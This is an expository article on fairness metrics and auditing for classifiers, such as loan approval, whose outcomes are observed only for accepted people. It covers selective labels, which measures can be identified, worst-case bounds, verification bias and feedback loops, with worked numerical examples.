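# Fair classification and fairness auditing when outcomes are seen only for accepted people

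## Decisions that reveal the outcome only for those accepted

Fair classification is the branch of machine learning concerned with accepting and rejecting people without putting one group, such as women or an ethnic minority, at a disadvantage by some stated measure. Fairness auditing checks an existing rule against such a measure. The standard methods for both start from a data set that gives everyone's outcome. A lender has no such data set, because it finds out whether a person repays only if it grants the loan. Employers, universities and courts that decide on bail have much the same problem.

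### What goes into the record

A lender records an applicant's features, such as income and past debts, and the group she belongs to. A model turns the features into a score, and the lender grants the loan if the score reaches a threshold. The lender can later see whether she repaid or defaulted only if it grants the loan. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) sets out this sequence in five steps for a lender that keeps retraining its model. The paper also has the lender publish the model first, and applicants may change their behaviour in response.

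In real loan files, a default appears only if the lender approved the applicant and the applicant then took the offered terms, as *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) points out. Theoretical work, however, mostly treats acceptance as one decision by one party. Lenders often fit their scoring models to accepted applicants alone and then apply them to all applicants, as *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) describes.

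Each person has features X, a group A and a label Y, which is 1 for a good outcome such as repayment and 0 for a bad one. The classifier f takes X and A as inputs, and f = 1 means acceptance. For a rejected applicant, Y is the outcome that would have followed if the lender had accepted them. Statisticians call this a potential outcome. In *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*, Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024) write it as Y(1) to distinguish it from the recorded outcome. They also assume that a decision about one person does not affect other people's outcomes.

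Researchers call feedback one-sided or partial when the true label appears only for people who receive the positive decision. "Selective labels" is the broader term for any data in which past decisions, by a person or an algorithm, determined whose labels were recorded.

To illustrate the definitions, suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, and suppose we also knew the outcomes that rejected applicants would have had if accepted.

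| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, repaid | 45 | 30 |
| Accepted, defaulted | 5 | 10 |
| Rejected, would have repaid | 15 | 20 |
| Rejected, would have defaulted | 35 | 40 |

The lender sees the counts for accepted people but only the totals for rejected people, 50 in group 1 and 60 in group 0.

### The measures

The usual definitions of group fairness come from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, who compared an older notion with two of their own. The older notion is demographic parity, which asks for equal acceptance rates:

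P[f = 1 | A = 1] = P[f = 1 | A = 0].

In the example the rates are 50% and 40%, so the lender misses parity by 10 percentage points. The calculation uses no labels.

Hardt and colleagues had two objections to demographic parity. First, a lender can satisfy it by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, so long as it accepts the same percentage of each. They noted that this can happen without ill will when there is little training data on one group. A lender that seldom lends to a group creates this shortage itself. Second, parity can rule out a perfect predictor. In the example, a perfect predictor would accept 60 people from group 1 and 50 from group 0, and would fail the test.

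Their alternatives compare people who have the same outcome. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people with a good outcome whom the classifier accepts, P[f = 1 | Y = 1, A = a]. It is 45 out of 60 (75%) in group 1 and 30 out of 50 (60%) in group 0. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people with a bad outcome whom the classifier accepts, P[f = 1 | Y = 0, A = a]. It is 5 out of 40 (12.5%) in group 1 and 10 out of 50 (20%) in group 0.

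Equal opportunity means equal TPR: people who would repay should have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. The example fails by 15 points. The name needs some care, because Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2020), in *Equal Opportunity in Online Classification with Partial Feedback*, use it for equal false positive rates as well, and state their main results for those. (They also code a bad outcome as −1 where others write 0.)

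Equalized odds requires both rates to match. The equalized odds gap is the larger of the two differences, which Das, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Cost Efficient Fairness Audit Under Partial Feedback*, write for any number of groups as

Δ = max over y of max over a, a′ of | P[f = 1 | Y = y, A = a] − P[f = 1 | Y = y, A = a′] |.

The differences in the example are 15 points for TPR and 7.5 for FPR, so Δ is 0.15.

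Precision reverses the conditioning in the TPR and gives the share of accepted people who repaid, P[Y = 1 | f = 1, A = a]. It is 45 out of 50 (90%) in group 1 and 30 out of 40 (75%) in group 0. Equal precision across groups is called predictive parity, or positive predictive value parity in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026). Precision and the TPR have the same numerator, the number of accepted people who repaid. The TPR's denominator also includes rejected people who would have repaid, so the TPR can't be calculated from observed outcomes alone when their labels are missing.

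Hardt and colleagues noted that checking their criteria requires only the joint distribution of decision, group and outcome. With two groups, this distribution is the eight numbers in the table, all of which they could assume were known. Under one-sided feedback, the lender knows the four numbers for accepted applicants but, for rejected applicants, only the sum of the two numbers in each group.

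A randomised classifier picks a rule by chance for each applicant, with fixed probabilities. Bechavod and colleagues give an extreme example with two rules, one that accepts all women and no men and another that accepts all men and no women. Each has an FPR gap of 100 points. If a lender tosses a coin between them for each applicant, everyone has an even chance of acceptance and the gap disappears, but the decisions don't distinguish good borrowers from bad ones. Randomising can also help when feedback is one-sided, because the lender accepts some people it would ordinarily refuse and so obtains labels for them.

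Regret counts the extra errors a learner makes over all rounds compared with the best rule in a stated class. Over T applicants, with f_t the classifier in round t, it is

Regret = Σ_t P[f_t ≠ Y] − min over π in the class of Σ_t P[π ≠ Y].

If a learner can expect to make 180 errors on 1,000 applicants and the best rule 150, the learner's regret is 30. Errors include both loans to people who default and refusals of people who would have repaid. The lender sees only the first kind, so it cannot calculate its regret from its files, and theorists have to prove bounds on it instead. Regret also depends on the set of rules from which the best one is chosen. Bechavod and colleagues compare their learner with the best randomised classifier that satisfies a fairness constraint, which is a lower standard than the most accurate classifier overall.

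### Who produced the data, and whether the missing label exists

In the simplest case, the classifier under study produced the data, so everyone it accepted has a label and no one else does. In the audit problem of Das and colleagues, the database holds X and A for everyone, and Y only for people the classifier accepted in the past.

Often, though, somebody else made the decisions. For example, a researcher may want to know how an algorithm f would have handled bail cases that human judges decided. If D is the judge's decision, with D = 1 for release, the record contains a label exactly when D = 1, whatever f would have done. The researcher therefore has outcomes for some defendants whom f would have detained, because the judge released them, but has none for the defendants whom f would have released and the judge detained.

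A worse problem is that the judge may have known things that were not recorded. Two defendants with identical records can differ in some way that the judge noticed, and then the outcomes of those who were released are a poor guide to what would have happened with those who were not. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, assume that the recorded features account for everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. Guerdan and colleagues allow the old decisions to depend on unrecorded information too, and as a result they get a range of possible answers instead of a single number. Which assumption is right depends on how the institution worked, and the records alone are seldom enough to tell. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that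 the evaluation data come from the same decision system that people want to improve.

Some missing labels exist but are hidden, while others exist only if the person is accepted. An email in the spam folder is either legitimate or not, and anyone who opens the folder can see which. A patient who was never tested still either has the disease or doesn't. But a refused loan creates no debt, so there is no repayment to observe. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) distinguishes these two cases and presents a method designed to handle either. The mathematics is often the same, but the difference matters to someone who has to collect the labels. An auditor can order a medical test for a patient who missed it, but can't obtain a repayment outcome for a loan refused last year. The most the auditor can do is have the lender grant loans to similar people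 now.

When doctors withdraw life support from a comatose patient and the patient dies, nobody can know whether the patient would have woken up. The outcome is revealed only if treatment continues. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025), in *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, studied 2,676 people resuscitated after cardiac arrest, 1,650 of whom had unknown outcomes for this reason. They trained models using ten defensible methods of handling the missing outcomes. The models performed about equally well on patients with known outcomes, so those patients gave no reason to prefer one method to another. Yet for 19.6% of the test patients with unknown outcomes, at least one method predicted no chance of recovery while another put the chance above 10%.

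One response is to ask experts to estimate the missing outcomes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 2,497 cardiac arrest patients. Of these, 1,429 had no usable outcome because doctors had limited treatment or because something else, such as organ failure, had intervened. Three to five experts estimated each of these patients' chance of recovery under continued treatment. Shen and colleagues treat the estimates as a record of what the experts believed, not as the truth. When they made their model agree more closely with the experts, it generally became less accurate on the patients whose outcomes were known. That could mean that the experts were wrong or that the two groups of patients differ, and the data cannot show which explanation is right.

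### The learner and the auditor

The learner's decisions determine which labels it sees. In the version of Bechavod and colleagues, the learner begins each round by committing to a randomised classifier. An applicant then arrives, drawn from a fixed but unknown population. The learner sees the applicant's features and group, makes a decision, and sees the label only if it accepts. It must respect the fairness limit in every round, even at the start, when it has almost no information about the population. The limit applies to the whole population, including people whose labels the learner will never see. A lender that equalised error rates only on the labels it had gathered could therefore believe it was meeting the limit while treating the groups very differently.

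An auditor judges a fixed classifier. In the formulation by Das and colleagues, the auditor must decide whether the classifier is fair or unfair. Given a tolerance γ and a margin ε, it counts as fair if Δ ≤ γ and unfair if Δ > γ + ε, and the auditor must give the right verdict with probability at least 1 − δ. If γ and ε are both 5 points, the lender in the example is unfair, since its gap is 15 points. A gap of 7 points lies between the two limits, so either verdict is acceptable. The auditor may also override a rejection to obtain a label, so the audit isn't limited to existing records.

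The law in several fields requires a firm to justify a rule by business necessity if the rule affects groups unevenly. A regulator may therefore want to know whether another model could have predicted about as well with a smaller disparity. Coston and colleagues designed their method to search for such a model, and a firm that wants to improve its own model can use it too.

### Where the problem comes from

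Learning theorists were the first to study this kind of decision. David Helmbold, Nick Littlestone and Philip Long presented it in the 1992 conference paper *Apple Tasting and Nearly One-Sided Learning* and gave a full account in the journal article *Apple tasting* (2000). In their model, a learner looks at an apple and either tastes it or throws it away. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner finds out whether an apple is good only by tasting it.

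Seeing outcomes only for accepted cases can greatly increase the number of mistakes, even without a fairness requirement. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) works out how many mistakes are unavoidable for different classes of rules. Suppose that exactly one of infinitely many varieties of apple is good. A learner that always saw the true outcome would make at most one mistake, because it could reject everything until it wrongly rejected the good variety, then accept that variety from then on. A learner that sees outcomes only for the apples it tastes would not detect that mistake, so it has to taste some apples it predicts are rotten. In the worst case, the lowest achievable expected number of mistakes over T apples is between √T/8 and 1 + 2√T, or about 12 to 201 for 10,000 apples. If instead exactly one variety is rotten, the learner can taste everything until it meets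 that variety, so it again makes at most one mistake. Nearly all the early learners for this problem chose at random when to taste; *Deterministic Apple Tasting* later gave the first widely applicable learner that doesn't use randomness.

The term "selective labels" comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), in which Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues wanted to compare algorithms with human decision-makers, such as bail judges, whose own choices had determined which outcomes could be observed. Credit analysts have an older method for the same problem, called reject inference, in which they fill in the missing outcomes of refused applicants or reweight the data to account for them.

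Bechavod and colleagues, whose work first appeared in 2019, introduced group fairness to the sequential problem. Earlier research on fair learning with limited feedback had required fairness between particular pairs of individuals and relied on strong assumptions about the data. Bechavod and colleagues instead required equal error rates across groups in every round, and they made far weaker assumptions. Research on auditing came later, and Das and colleagues describe their 2025 paper as the first study of fairness audits under partial feedback.

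## What one-sided data can and cannot say about fairness

For each group of applicants, a lender's records show how many accepted people repaid, how many accepted people defaulted, and how many people were rejected. Some fairness measures can be calculated from these counts alone. Others depend on whether the rejected people would have repaid, and more records of the same kind do not help determine that. Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of the same kind would determine its exact value.

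### Which measures the records fix

Suppose first that the classifier under study made all the past decisions, and that 1,000 people from each of two groups applied for a loan. The lender accepted 600 people from group A, of whom 480 repaid and 120 defaulted. It accepted 300 from group B, of whom 240 repaid and 60 defaulted. It rejected 400 people from A and 700 from B.

The acceptance rates are 60% and 30%, so the lender misses demographic parity by 30 points. Precision is 480/600 in group A and 240/300 in group B, or 80% in both, so predictive parity holds exactly. Neither calculation needs any assumption about the rejected people.

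The TPR is different. For a group a it is

TPR = P[f = 1, Y = 1 | A = a] / P[Y = 1 | A = a].

The numerator is the share of the group that the lender accepted and that repaid. In group A, this is 0.48. Only the denominator is unknown, because it includes rejected people who would have repaid.

Let u be the number of rejected people in a group who would have repaid. For the two groups,

TPR of A = 480 / (480 + u_A), TPR of B = 240 / (240 + u_B),

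FPR of A = 120 / (520 − u_A), FPR of B = 60 / (760 − u_B).

The 520 is the 120 accepted people who defaulted plus all 400 rejected people, and the 760 is calculated the same way. Since u_A can be anything from 0 to 400 and u_B from 0 to 700, each measure has a range of possible values.

| Measure | Identified? | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | Yes | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Precision | Yes | 0.80 | 0.80 |
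| TPR | No | 0.545 to 1 | 0.255 to 1 |
| FPR | No | 0.231 to 1 | 0.079 to 1 |
| Accuracy (share of correct decisions) | No | 0.48 to 0.88 | 0.24 to 0.94 |
| Share of all applicants who would repay | No | 0.48 to 0.88 | 0.24 to 0.94 |
| Share of rejected people who would repay | No | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

These ranges don't depend on sample size, so a lender with a million applicants in the same proportions would get the same table. Knowing more about the rejected people doesn't narrow the ranges either, unless one assumes something about how their features relate to repayment. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, make this precise for binary outcomes. If nothing restricts how the past decisions were made, the observed data are consistent with any probability of a good outcome for the unlabelled people, however it varies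 with their features and group. Accuracy varies across these possibilities, while acceptance rates stay fixed. Liu and colleagues also work out what this means for the whole set of alternative classifiers.

The split matters in American disparate impact cases, where a plaintiff can defeat a firm's business necessity defense by producing an alternative that serves the business equally well, usually meaning with equal accuracy, and has a smaller gap in acceptance rates. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, observe that once a model is in use, a court can compute the gap in acceptance rates from a list of its decisions and the applicants' groups. The court can't compute accuracy this way, because rejected applicants have no outcomes and accepted ones may take years to repay.

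Laufer and colleagues show that a test of an alternative model is too easy to pass if it measures accuracy on the data the firm used to build its model and the gap on later records. As long as no two applicants are identical, a rule can accept exactly the people in the old data who had good outcomes and everyone in the new data. This rule is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no gap on the new, but no lender could use it. They conclude that a court has to judge how an alternative would perform on people who are not in the data, which requires a standard of reasonableness as well as measurements.

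### Why accepted people alone give the wrong answer

A natural shortcut is to drop everyone without a label and compute the error rates on the rest. Proposition 3.1 of Valdrighi and colleagues shows that for equal opportunity this always gives the same answer. The TPR among accepted people is

P[f = 1 | Y = 1, f = 1, A = a] = 1,

because everyone in the sample was accepted. It is 1 in every group, so the measured gap is 1 − 1 = 0 whatever the lender did. The FPR among accepted people is also 1, by the same reasoning, and so the measured equalized odds gap is always zero as well.

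The proposition also covers accuracy parity, which asks for equal accuracy across groups, and qualification parity, which asks that the same share of each group would have a good outcome. (Qualification parity describes the population more than the classifier, but a lender's decisions can change it over time.) Among accepted people both of these turn into a comparison of precision, since accepting someone is correct exactly when that person repays. By Bayes' rule,

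precision = (share of the group who would repay) × TPR / (acceptance rate).

Two groups can therefore have equal precision while all three quantities on the right differ, as in the example. Precision there is 80% in both groups, so a lender that looked only at accepted people would measure a gap of zero on all three criteria. Valdrighi and colleagues warn that a learner trained to close the measured gap may learn to select people so that the labels of those accepted look alike across groups, which would hide the real gap.

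They measured the consequences in a simulated lending market, where an applicant's credit score ran from 1 to 10, rising by one after a repayment and falling by one after a default. They used POCAR, a learning algorithm that is penalized when its unfairness exceeds a limit, here a TPR gap of 0.05. When POCAR computed the gap from accepted people only, the true gap averaged 0.37, close to the 0.38 of a standard algorithm with no fairness requirement. When it was given every applicant's true label, the gap fell to 0.05. Two other fairness algorithms that used only accepted people ended at 0.30 and 0.41. POCAR earned about 1,157 units of reward with every applicant's label and 1,627 with accepted people only, so using only accepted people hid both the unfairness and the reward lost by removing it.

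Medical researchers know a milder form of the error as verification bias, which arises when doctors confirm a diagnosis mostly in patients who tested positive. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives a hypothetical example with 500 people who have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and 5 of those have cancer. Using only the people who had a biopsy, the scan's TPR is 50/55, or 91%, and its FPR is 25/60, or 42%. If the people who had biopsies are typical of others with the same scan result, the true figures are about 57% and 9%. A lender's position is more extreme, like doing no biopsies on people with normal scans, which would push both measured rates to 100%.

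The usual correction in medicine, due to Begg and Greenes, takes the disease rate among verified patients with a given test result and applies it to the unverified patients with the same result. It needs some verified patients who tested negative. In *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022) applied it to a prostate cancer study in which 403 men had three screening tests each. Of these, 221 tested negative on all three, and only one of them had a biopsy, because a computer reading of his scan had flagged something. The estimated cancer rate for the other 220 depends on him alone, so it can only be 0% or 100%. Day and colleagues repeat the standard advice to biopsy a random share of those who test negative. A lender that never accepts anyone below its threshold has no outcomes for that group, so it can't use the correction there.

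### How large the gap could be

Even without the missing labels, we can calculate the lowest and highest possible gap in TPR (A minus B). If all 400 rejected people in group A would have repaid and none of the 700 in group B would have, the TPRs are 0.545 and 1, and the gap is −0.455. If none of A's rejected people would have repaid and all of B's would have, the TPRs are 1 and 0.255, and the gap is 0.745. The gap could also be anything in between, so the records don't show which group the lender treats worse.

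The range for the TPR gap always includes zero if someone in each group was accepted and repaid. If no rejected person would have repaid, the lender accepted everyone who would have, and the TPR is 1 in both groups. A lender that claims all its refusals were correct is assuming this case. One-sided records alone therefore cannot prove that a lender violates equal opportunity. They also cannot prove that FPRs differ, because if every rejected person would have repaid, the FPR is 1 in both groups.

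Proving that a lender is fair is possible in principle, but only for one that rejects hardly anybody. In the worst case one group's TPR is 1 and the other's is as low as its range allows. The shortfall from 1 is

(number rejected) / (number accepted who repaid + number rejected).

To guarantee a TPR gap of at most 5 points, this fraction must be at most 0.05 in each group. The lender may then reject at most one person for every 19 accepted people who repay. In the example, the 480 and 240 repayments would allow 25 rejections in group A and 12 in group B, but the lender made 400 and 700. The FPR limits are tighter because they depend on the number of accepted people who defaulted, which is smaller than the number who repaid. They would allow 6 rejections in group A and 3 in group B.

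### Why TPR and FPR together say more

A group's TPR and FPR depend on the same unknown, u. A large u lowers the TPR, because the lender turned away many good borrowers, and raises the FPR, because it turned away few bad ones. The value of u that is best for one measure may therefore be poor for the other.

The TPRs could be equal, which happens whenever u_A = 2u_B. For instance, if u_A = 200 and u_B = 100, both TPRs are 0.706, but the FPRs are 0.375 for A and 0.091 for B. The FPRs could also be equal, which happens when u_A = 2u_B − 1,000. If u_A = 200 and u_B = 600, both FPRs are 0.375, but the TPRs are 0.706 for A and 0.286 for B.

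The two conditions can't hold together. To see why in general, note that dividing the share of a group that was accepted and repaid by the TPR gives the share who would repay. Dividing the share that was accepted and defaulted by the FPR gives the share who would default. These must add up to the whole group:

0.48 / TPR + 0.12 / FPR = 1 in group A,

0.24 / TPR + 0.06 / FPR = 1 in group B.

If both groups had the same TPR and the same FPR, the left side for A would be twice the left side for B, so they could not both equal 1. For the same reason, equalized odds is impossible whenever one group has both a larger share of members who were accepted and repaid and a larger share who were accepted and defaulted.

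The lender's distance from equalized odds, measured as the larger of the TPR and FPR gaps between the groups, is at least 0.147 and at most 0.921. If none of A's rejected people would have repaid (u_A = 0), raising u_B from zero widens the TPR gap and at first narrows the FPR gap. The larger gap is therefore smallest when the two are about equal, at u_B = 41, where the TPRs are 1 and 0.854 and the FPRs are 0.231 and 0.083. Any u_A above zero raises group A's FPR, so keeping the FPR gap down to 0.147 takes a larger u_B, which pushes group B's TPR more than 0.147 below group A's. Every other way of filling in the labels therefore leaves a larger gap. The worst case is u_A = 400 and u_B = 0, where the FPRs differ by 0.921.

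An auditor using Das and colleagues' definition could thus declare this lender unfair at any tolerance below 14.7 points without requesting new labels, but could not declare it fair at any tolerance below 92.1 points. A regulator that cared only about equal opportunity would have learned nothing, since equal TPRs are still possible. These conclusions treat the counts as exact, whereas a real audit would have to allow for sampling error.

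Often the records are not enough to determine whether equalized odds holds either. In the earlier example with 100 applicants per group, the lender accepted 45 people from group 1 who repaid and 5 who defaulted. From group 0, it accepted 30 who repaid and 10 who defaulted. Group 1 has more accepted repayers and fewer accepted defaulters, so the argument above doesn't apply. If 30 of group 1's rejected people and 20 of group 0's would have repaid, then both groups have a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 20%, and the lender satisfies equalized odds exactly. Its real gap was 15 points, but nobody could have shown from its records that there was a gap.

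For the lender with 1,000 applicants per group, suppose the truth is as follows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected, would have repaid | 100 | 260 |
| Rejected, would have defaulted | 300 | 440 |
| TPR | 480/580 = 0.828 | 240/500 = 0.48 |
| FPR | 120/420 = 0.286 | 60/500 = 0.12 |
| Accuracy | 0.78 | 0.68 |

The TPRs differ by 0.348 and the FPRs by 0.166, so the equalized odds gap is the larger of these, 0.348. Someone who would repay has slightly less than a 50% chance of getting a loan in group B and more than an 80% chance in group A.

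### Comparisons that do not need the missing labels

One-sided data can sometimes show how two tests' error rates compare even when the rates themselves can't be estimated, because the unknown denominator cancels. Broemeling (2011), in *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias*, gives a hypothetical case of 82 patients who have both a CT scan and an MRI scan for lung cancer. Doctors take a biopsy only if at least one scan is positive, so the cancer status of 21 patients is unknown. CT was positive for 26 patients with cancer and MRI for 23. The total number of patients with cancer is unknown but is the same for both scans, so the TPR of CT is 26/23, or 1.13, times that of MRI. CT also had 13 false positives and MRI had 17, so the FPR of CT is 0.76 times that of MRI. CT is therefore better on both measures, although neither scan's TPR or FPR can be estimated.

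The same method works for a lender considering a stricter rule, because everyone the stricter rule accepts already has a label. Suppose the stricter rule would accept 500 people from group A, of whom 420 repaid, and 200 from group B, of whom 180 repaid. The TPR would fall to 420/480 of its old value in A, a 12.5% drop, and to 180/240 in B, a 25% drop. Good borrowers in group B would lose proportionally more, whatever the hidden labels are.

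The stricter rule would raise the ratio of A's TPR to B's by a sixth, but the lender can't tell whether that makes it less fair without knowing the starting ratio. With the true labels, the ratio rises from 1.72 to 2.01, which is further from equality. If group B had started with a much higher TPR than group A, the same change would have moved the ratio closer to equality. The lender can't calculate the starting ratio because the number of people who would repay is unknown in each group and may differ between them. That number cancels only when comparing rules within the same group.

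Economists have long looked for discrimination using the two measures that are identified. A benchmark test compares acceptance rates. An outcome test, which goes back to Gary Becker, compares precision. If accepted members of one group repay more often, the lender may have held them to a higher standard. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) examines a known flaw in the outcome test. Precision is an average over everyone above the threshold, including people far above it, so it can differ between groups even if the threshold is the same. Using data on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina, the paper found that this flaw can make the test misleading in practice.

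Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, illustrate the flaw in comparing repayment rates alone with a lender that accepts everyone whose chance of repaying is at least 50%. In their example, 71% of borrowers in one group repay and 64% in the other, only because applicants in the first group are generally safer. They therefore require the tests based on acceptance rates and repayment rates to agree. If a group has a lower acceptance rate and a higher repayment rate among those accepted, they conclude that it faced a higher threshold.

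This conclusion needs an assumption, the monotone likelihood ratio property. Roughly, as one moves from riskier to safer applicants, the proportion belonging to a given group must keep rising or keep falling. The proof supposes that group 1 did not face a higher threshold than group 0 and shows that the two tests can't both point to discrimination against group 1:

- If group 0 is the riskier group overall, fewer of its members clear any given threshold. Group 1 has a threshold that is no higher, so its acceptance rate is at least as high, and the benchmark test doesn't accuse the lender.
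- If group 0 is the safer group overall, its members above any given threshold are still safer on average. A lower threshold for group 1 would only reduce group 1's repayment rate, so the outcome test doesn't accuse the lender.

The assumption can fail when it is easier to tell good from bad borrowers in one group than in the other. Gaebler and Goel give an example in which a single threshold produces an acceptance rate of 50% and a repayment rate of 62% in one group, compared with 38% and 67% in the other, and their test wrongly indicates a double standard. They checked the assumption on data from lending, law school admissions, bail and police searches, and it held approximately in all four. But they had repayment outcomes only for people who received loans, so the lending check itself relies on one-sided data. The combined test found widespread discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic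 people when applied to 2.8 million police stops in California.

Error rates can also differ between groups without a double standard. In the example with groups A and B, the TPR gap is 34.8 points, but precision is equal, so the two tests give different results and the method finds no evidence of discrimination. More labels would not settle whether that gap is unfair when both groups face the same threshold, because the answer depends on which definition of fairness is used.

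### When someone else made the past decisions

Precision is identified only if the record contains labels for the people the classifier accepts. For example, a bank may want to replace a loan officer with a new classifier f, which would accept some people the officer refused. The record has no labels for those people, so the precision of f is not identified. The acceptance rate of f is still identified, because the bank can run f on every past applicant.

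Suppose a loan officer made the decisions about group B, and that the new classifier would divide the same 1,000 people as follows.

| | f would accept | f would reject |
|---|---|---|
| Officer accepted, repaid | 210 | 30 |
| Officer accepted, defaulted | 40 | 20 |
| Officer rejected, outcome unknown | 100 | 600 |

The precision of f is at least 210/350, or 0.60, and at most 310/350, or 0.886. For the TPR there are now two sets of missing labels, and they work in opposite directions. The lowest TPR arises if the 100 would all default and the 600 would all repay:

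210 / (210 + 30 + 600) = 0.25.

The highest arises if the 100 would all repay and the 600 would all default:

(210 + 100) / (210 + 100 + 30) = 0.912.

By the same method, the FPR is between 0.061 (40/660) and 0.875 (140/160). *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* derives such bounds for a large class of performance measures and for their differences between groups. It builds on the econometrician Charles Manski's work, begun in the late 1980s, on what can be learned from selectively observed outcomes. These worst-case bounds are one extreme of the paper's framework. The other extreme assumes that rejected and accepted people with the same recorded features are equally likely to have a good outcome, which shrinks the range to a single number.

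Both upper limits are now below 1. The officer accepted 50 people whom the new classifier f would reject, and 30 of them repaid, so the bank knows that f would miss some good borrowers. If the TPR of f in group A were certain to exceed 0.912, the old records would be enough to prove that f violates equal opportunity, which a lender's own one-sided records can never do.

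## How past decisions distort the training data, and how exploration corrects it

A lender usually trains its next scoring model on the repayments and defaults of people it accepted using the last one. If the lender rejected good borrowers because of the last model, it may reject the same kind of people when it uses the next one.

### How an error persists

Suppose a lender needs at least 70% of its borrowers to repay, and 80% of applicants with middling credit scores would repay in each of two groups. It has lent to 100 such applicants from group A and five from group B. It will keep lending to middling applicants from a group only if at least 70% of that group's past middling borrowers repaid. Group A has less than a 1% chance of falling below 70%. Group B has a 26% chance, because it falls below 70% if two or more of its five borrowers default.

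If a lender underestimates how likely middling applicants from group B are to repay, it stops lending to them and gets no more labels from them, so the estimate stays uncorrected. Overestimates tend to be short-lived, because the lender keeps lending to the group and sees the defaults. The errors that last are therefore mostly underestimates, and they are most likely for the groups the lender knows least about.

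The loop can also start from bias. *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* (Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis, 2024) describes a model that overstates the risk of lending to one group. The lender then grants that group fewer loans and learns less about it, and later models trained on the skewed records repeat the bias or make it worse. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Danielle Ensign and colleagues, 2018) is an early study of such loops. Police departments may use recorded crime to decide where to patrol, but patrols record crime mainly where they go, so heavy patrols in a district can keep producing the records used to justify them.

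Frequent retraining may not break the feedback loop. In their paper on performative prediction, Valdrighi and colleagues construct an extreme case in which every applicant would repay. A single feature equals −1 for 90% of applicants and +1 for the rest. The model multiplies this feature by a weight θ, between 0 and some maximum, and the lender accepts anyone whose result is at least zero. Training on everyone's labels would set θ to 0, and the lender would accept everybody. But if θ starts above 0, the lender accepts only the +1 applicants. They all repay, so retraining on their labels pushes θ to its maximum, and the lender keeps rejecting the other 90%.

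### Why a fairness constraint does not repair the records

A lender can require equal error rates when it trains the new model and still have this problem. In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) study data produced by a prejudiced past policy. They prove that a rule adjusted for fairness on such data reflects the same prejudices when it is applied to the population. They call the unfairness that remains after the adjustment residual unfairness.

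Suppose 100 people in each of two groups would repay a loan. A loan officer accepted 90 of them in group A but only 40 in group B. A bank trains a new rule on the officer's records and requires equal true positive rates (TPR). Among the people the officer accepted, the new rule accepts 80% of the good borrowers in each group. The good borrowers the officer rejected tend to look weaker on paper, and the new rule accepts only 20% of them.

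| People who would repay | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| With a label | 90 | 40 |
| With a label, accepted by the new rule | 72 | 32 |
| Without a label | 10 | 60 |
| Without a label, accepted by the new rule | 2 | 12 |
| TPR the bank measures | 80% | 80% |
| TPR in the population | 74% | 44% |

The bank measures no gap, but the real gap is 30 points. The constraint has still helped, since the officer's own gap was 50 points. If the new rule had accepted 80% of the unlabelled good borrowers as well, the gap would have been zero. The bank cannot calculate the real gap because it has no labels for the people the officer rejected.

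### When a fixed threshold gets stuck

Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, asked whether a lender that starts with a bad rule can learn its way to a good one. They value a policy π by the lender's average profit per applicant, less a penalty for unfairness:

v(π) = E[π(X, A) · (P(Y = 1 | X, A) − c)] − (λ/2) · (gap in acceptance rates)².

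Here π(X, A) is the probability of accepting an applicant, c is the repayment rate at which the lender breaks even, and λ sets the weight on fairness. They measure fairness by demographic parity, so the missing labels affect only the profit.

Their first result concerns a lender whose initial fixed threshold rejects some applicants worth accepting. The records contain no outcomes for these people, so a new rule looks equally good on the records whether it accepts them or not. At least one of the rules that look best therefore still rejects them and is worse than the true optimum. Collecting more records under the same threshold doesn't help.

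To illustrate this, they simulated a bank that breaks even when 70% of borrowers repay. The bank began with a fixed credit score threshold between 500 and 800, fitted a logistic regression to the outcomes of the people it accepted, and then used the regression to make decisions. For each starting threshold, the simulation drew 10,000 FICO scores from a population that was 80% white and 20% Black. Starting at 650 or higher led to essentially useless decisions however much data the bank collected, while lower starting thresholds could lead to nearly optimal ones. The high thresholds did achieve demographic parity, but a useless rule can do that by accepting everybody or nobody.

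The second result concerns repeated retraining when the first rule is stricter than the best one. An update is "non-exploring" if it accepts nobody whom the previous rule would have rejected. If each update is non-exploring with probability at least 1 − δ, then after T updates the lender has reached the best rule with probability at most Tδ. With ten updates and δ = 1%, the lender has at least a 90% chance of not having reached it. The proof adds up each update's chance of accepting some previously rejected people, which is at most δ, because the lender can't reach the best rule without such an update. Algorithms that change a rule only when they find errors in the training data, such as gradient-boosted trees, make non-exploring updates once they fit that data perfectly.

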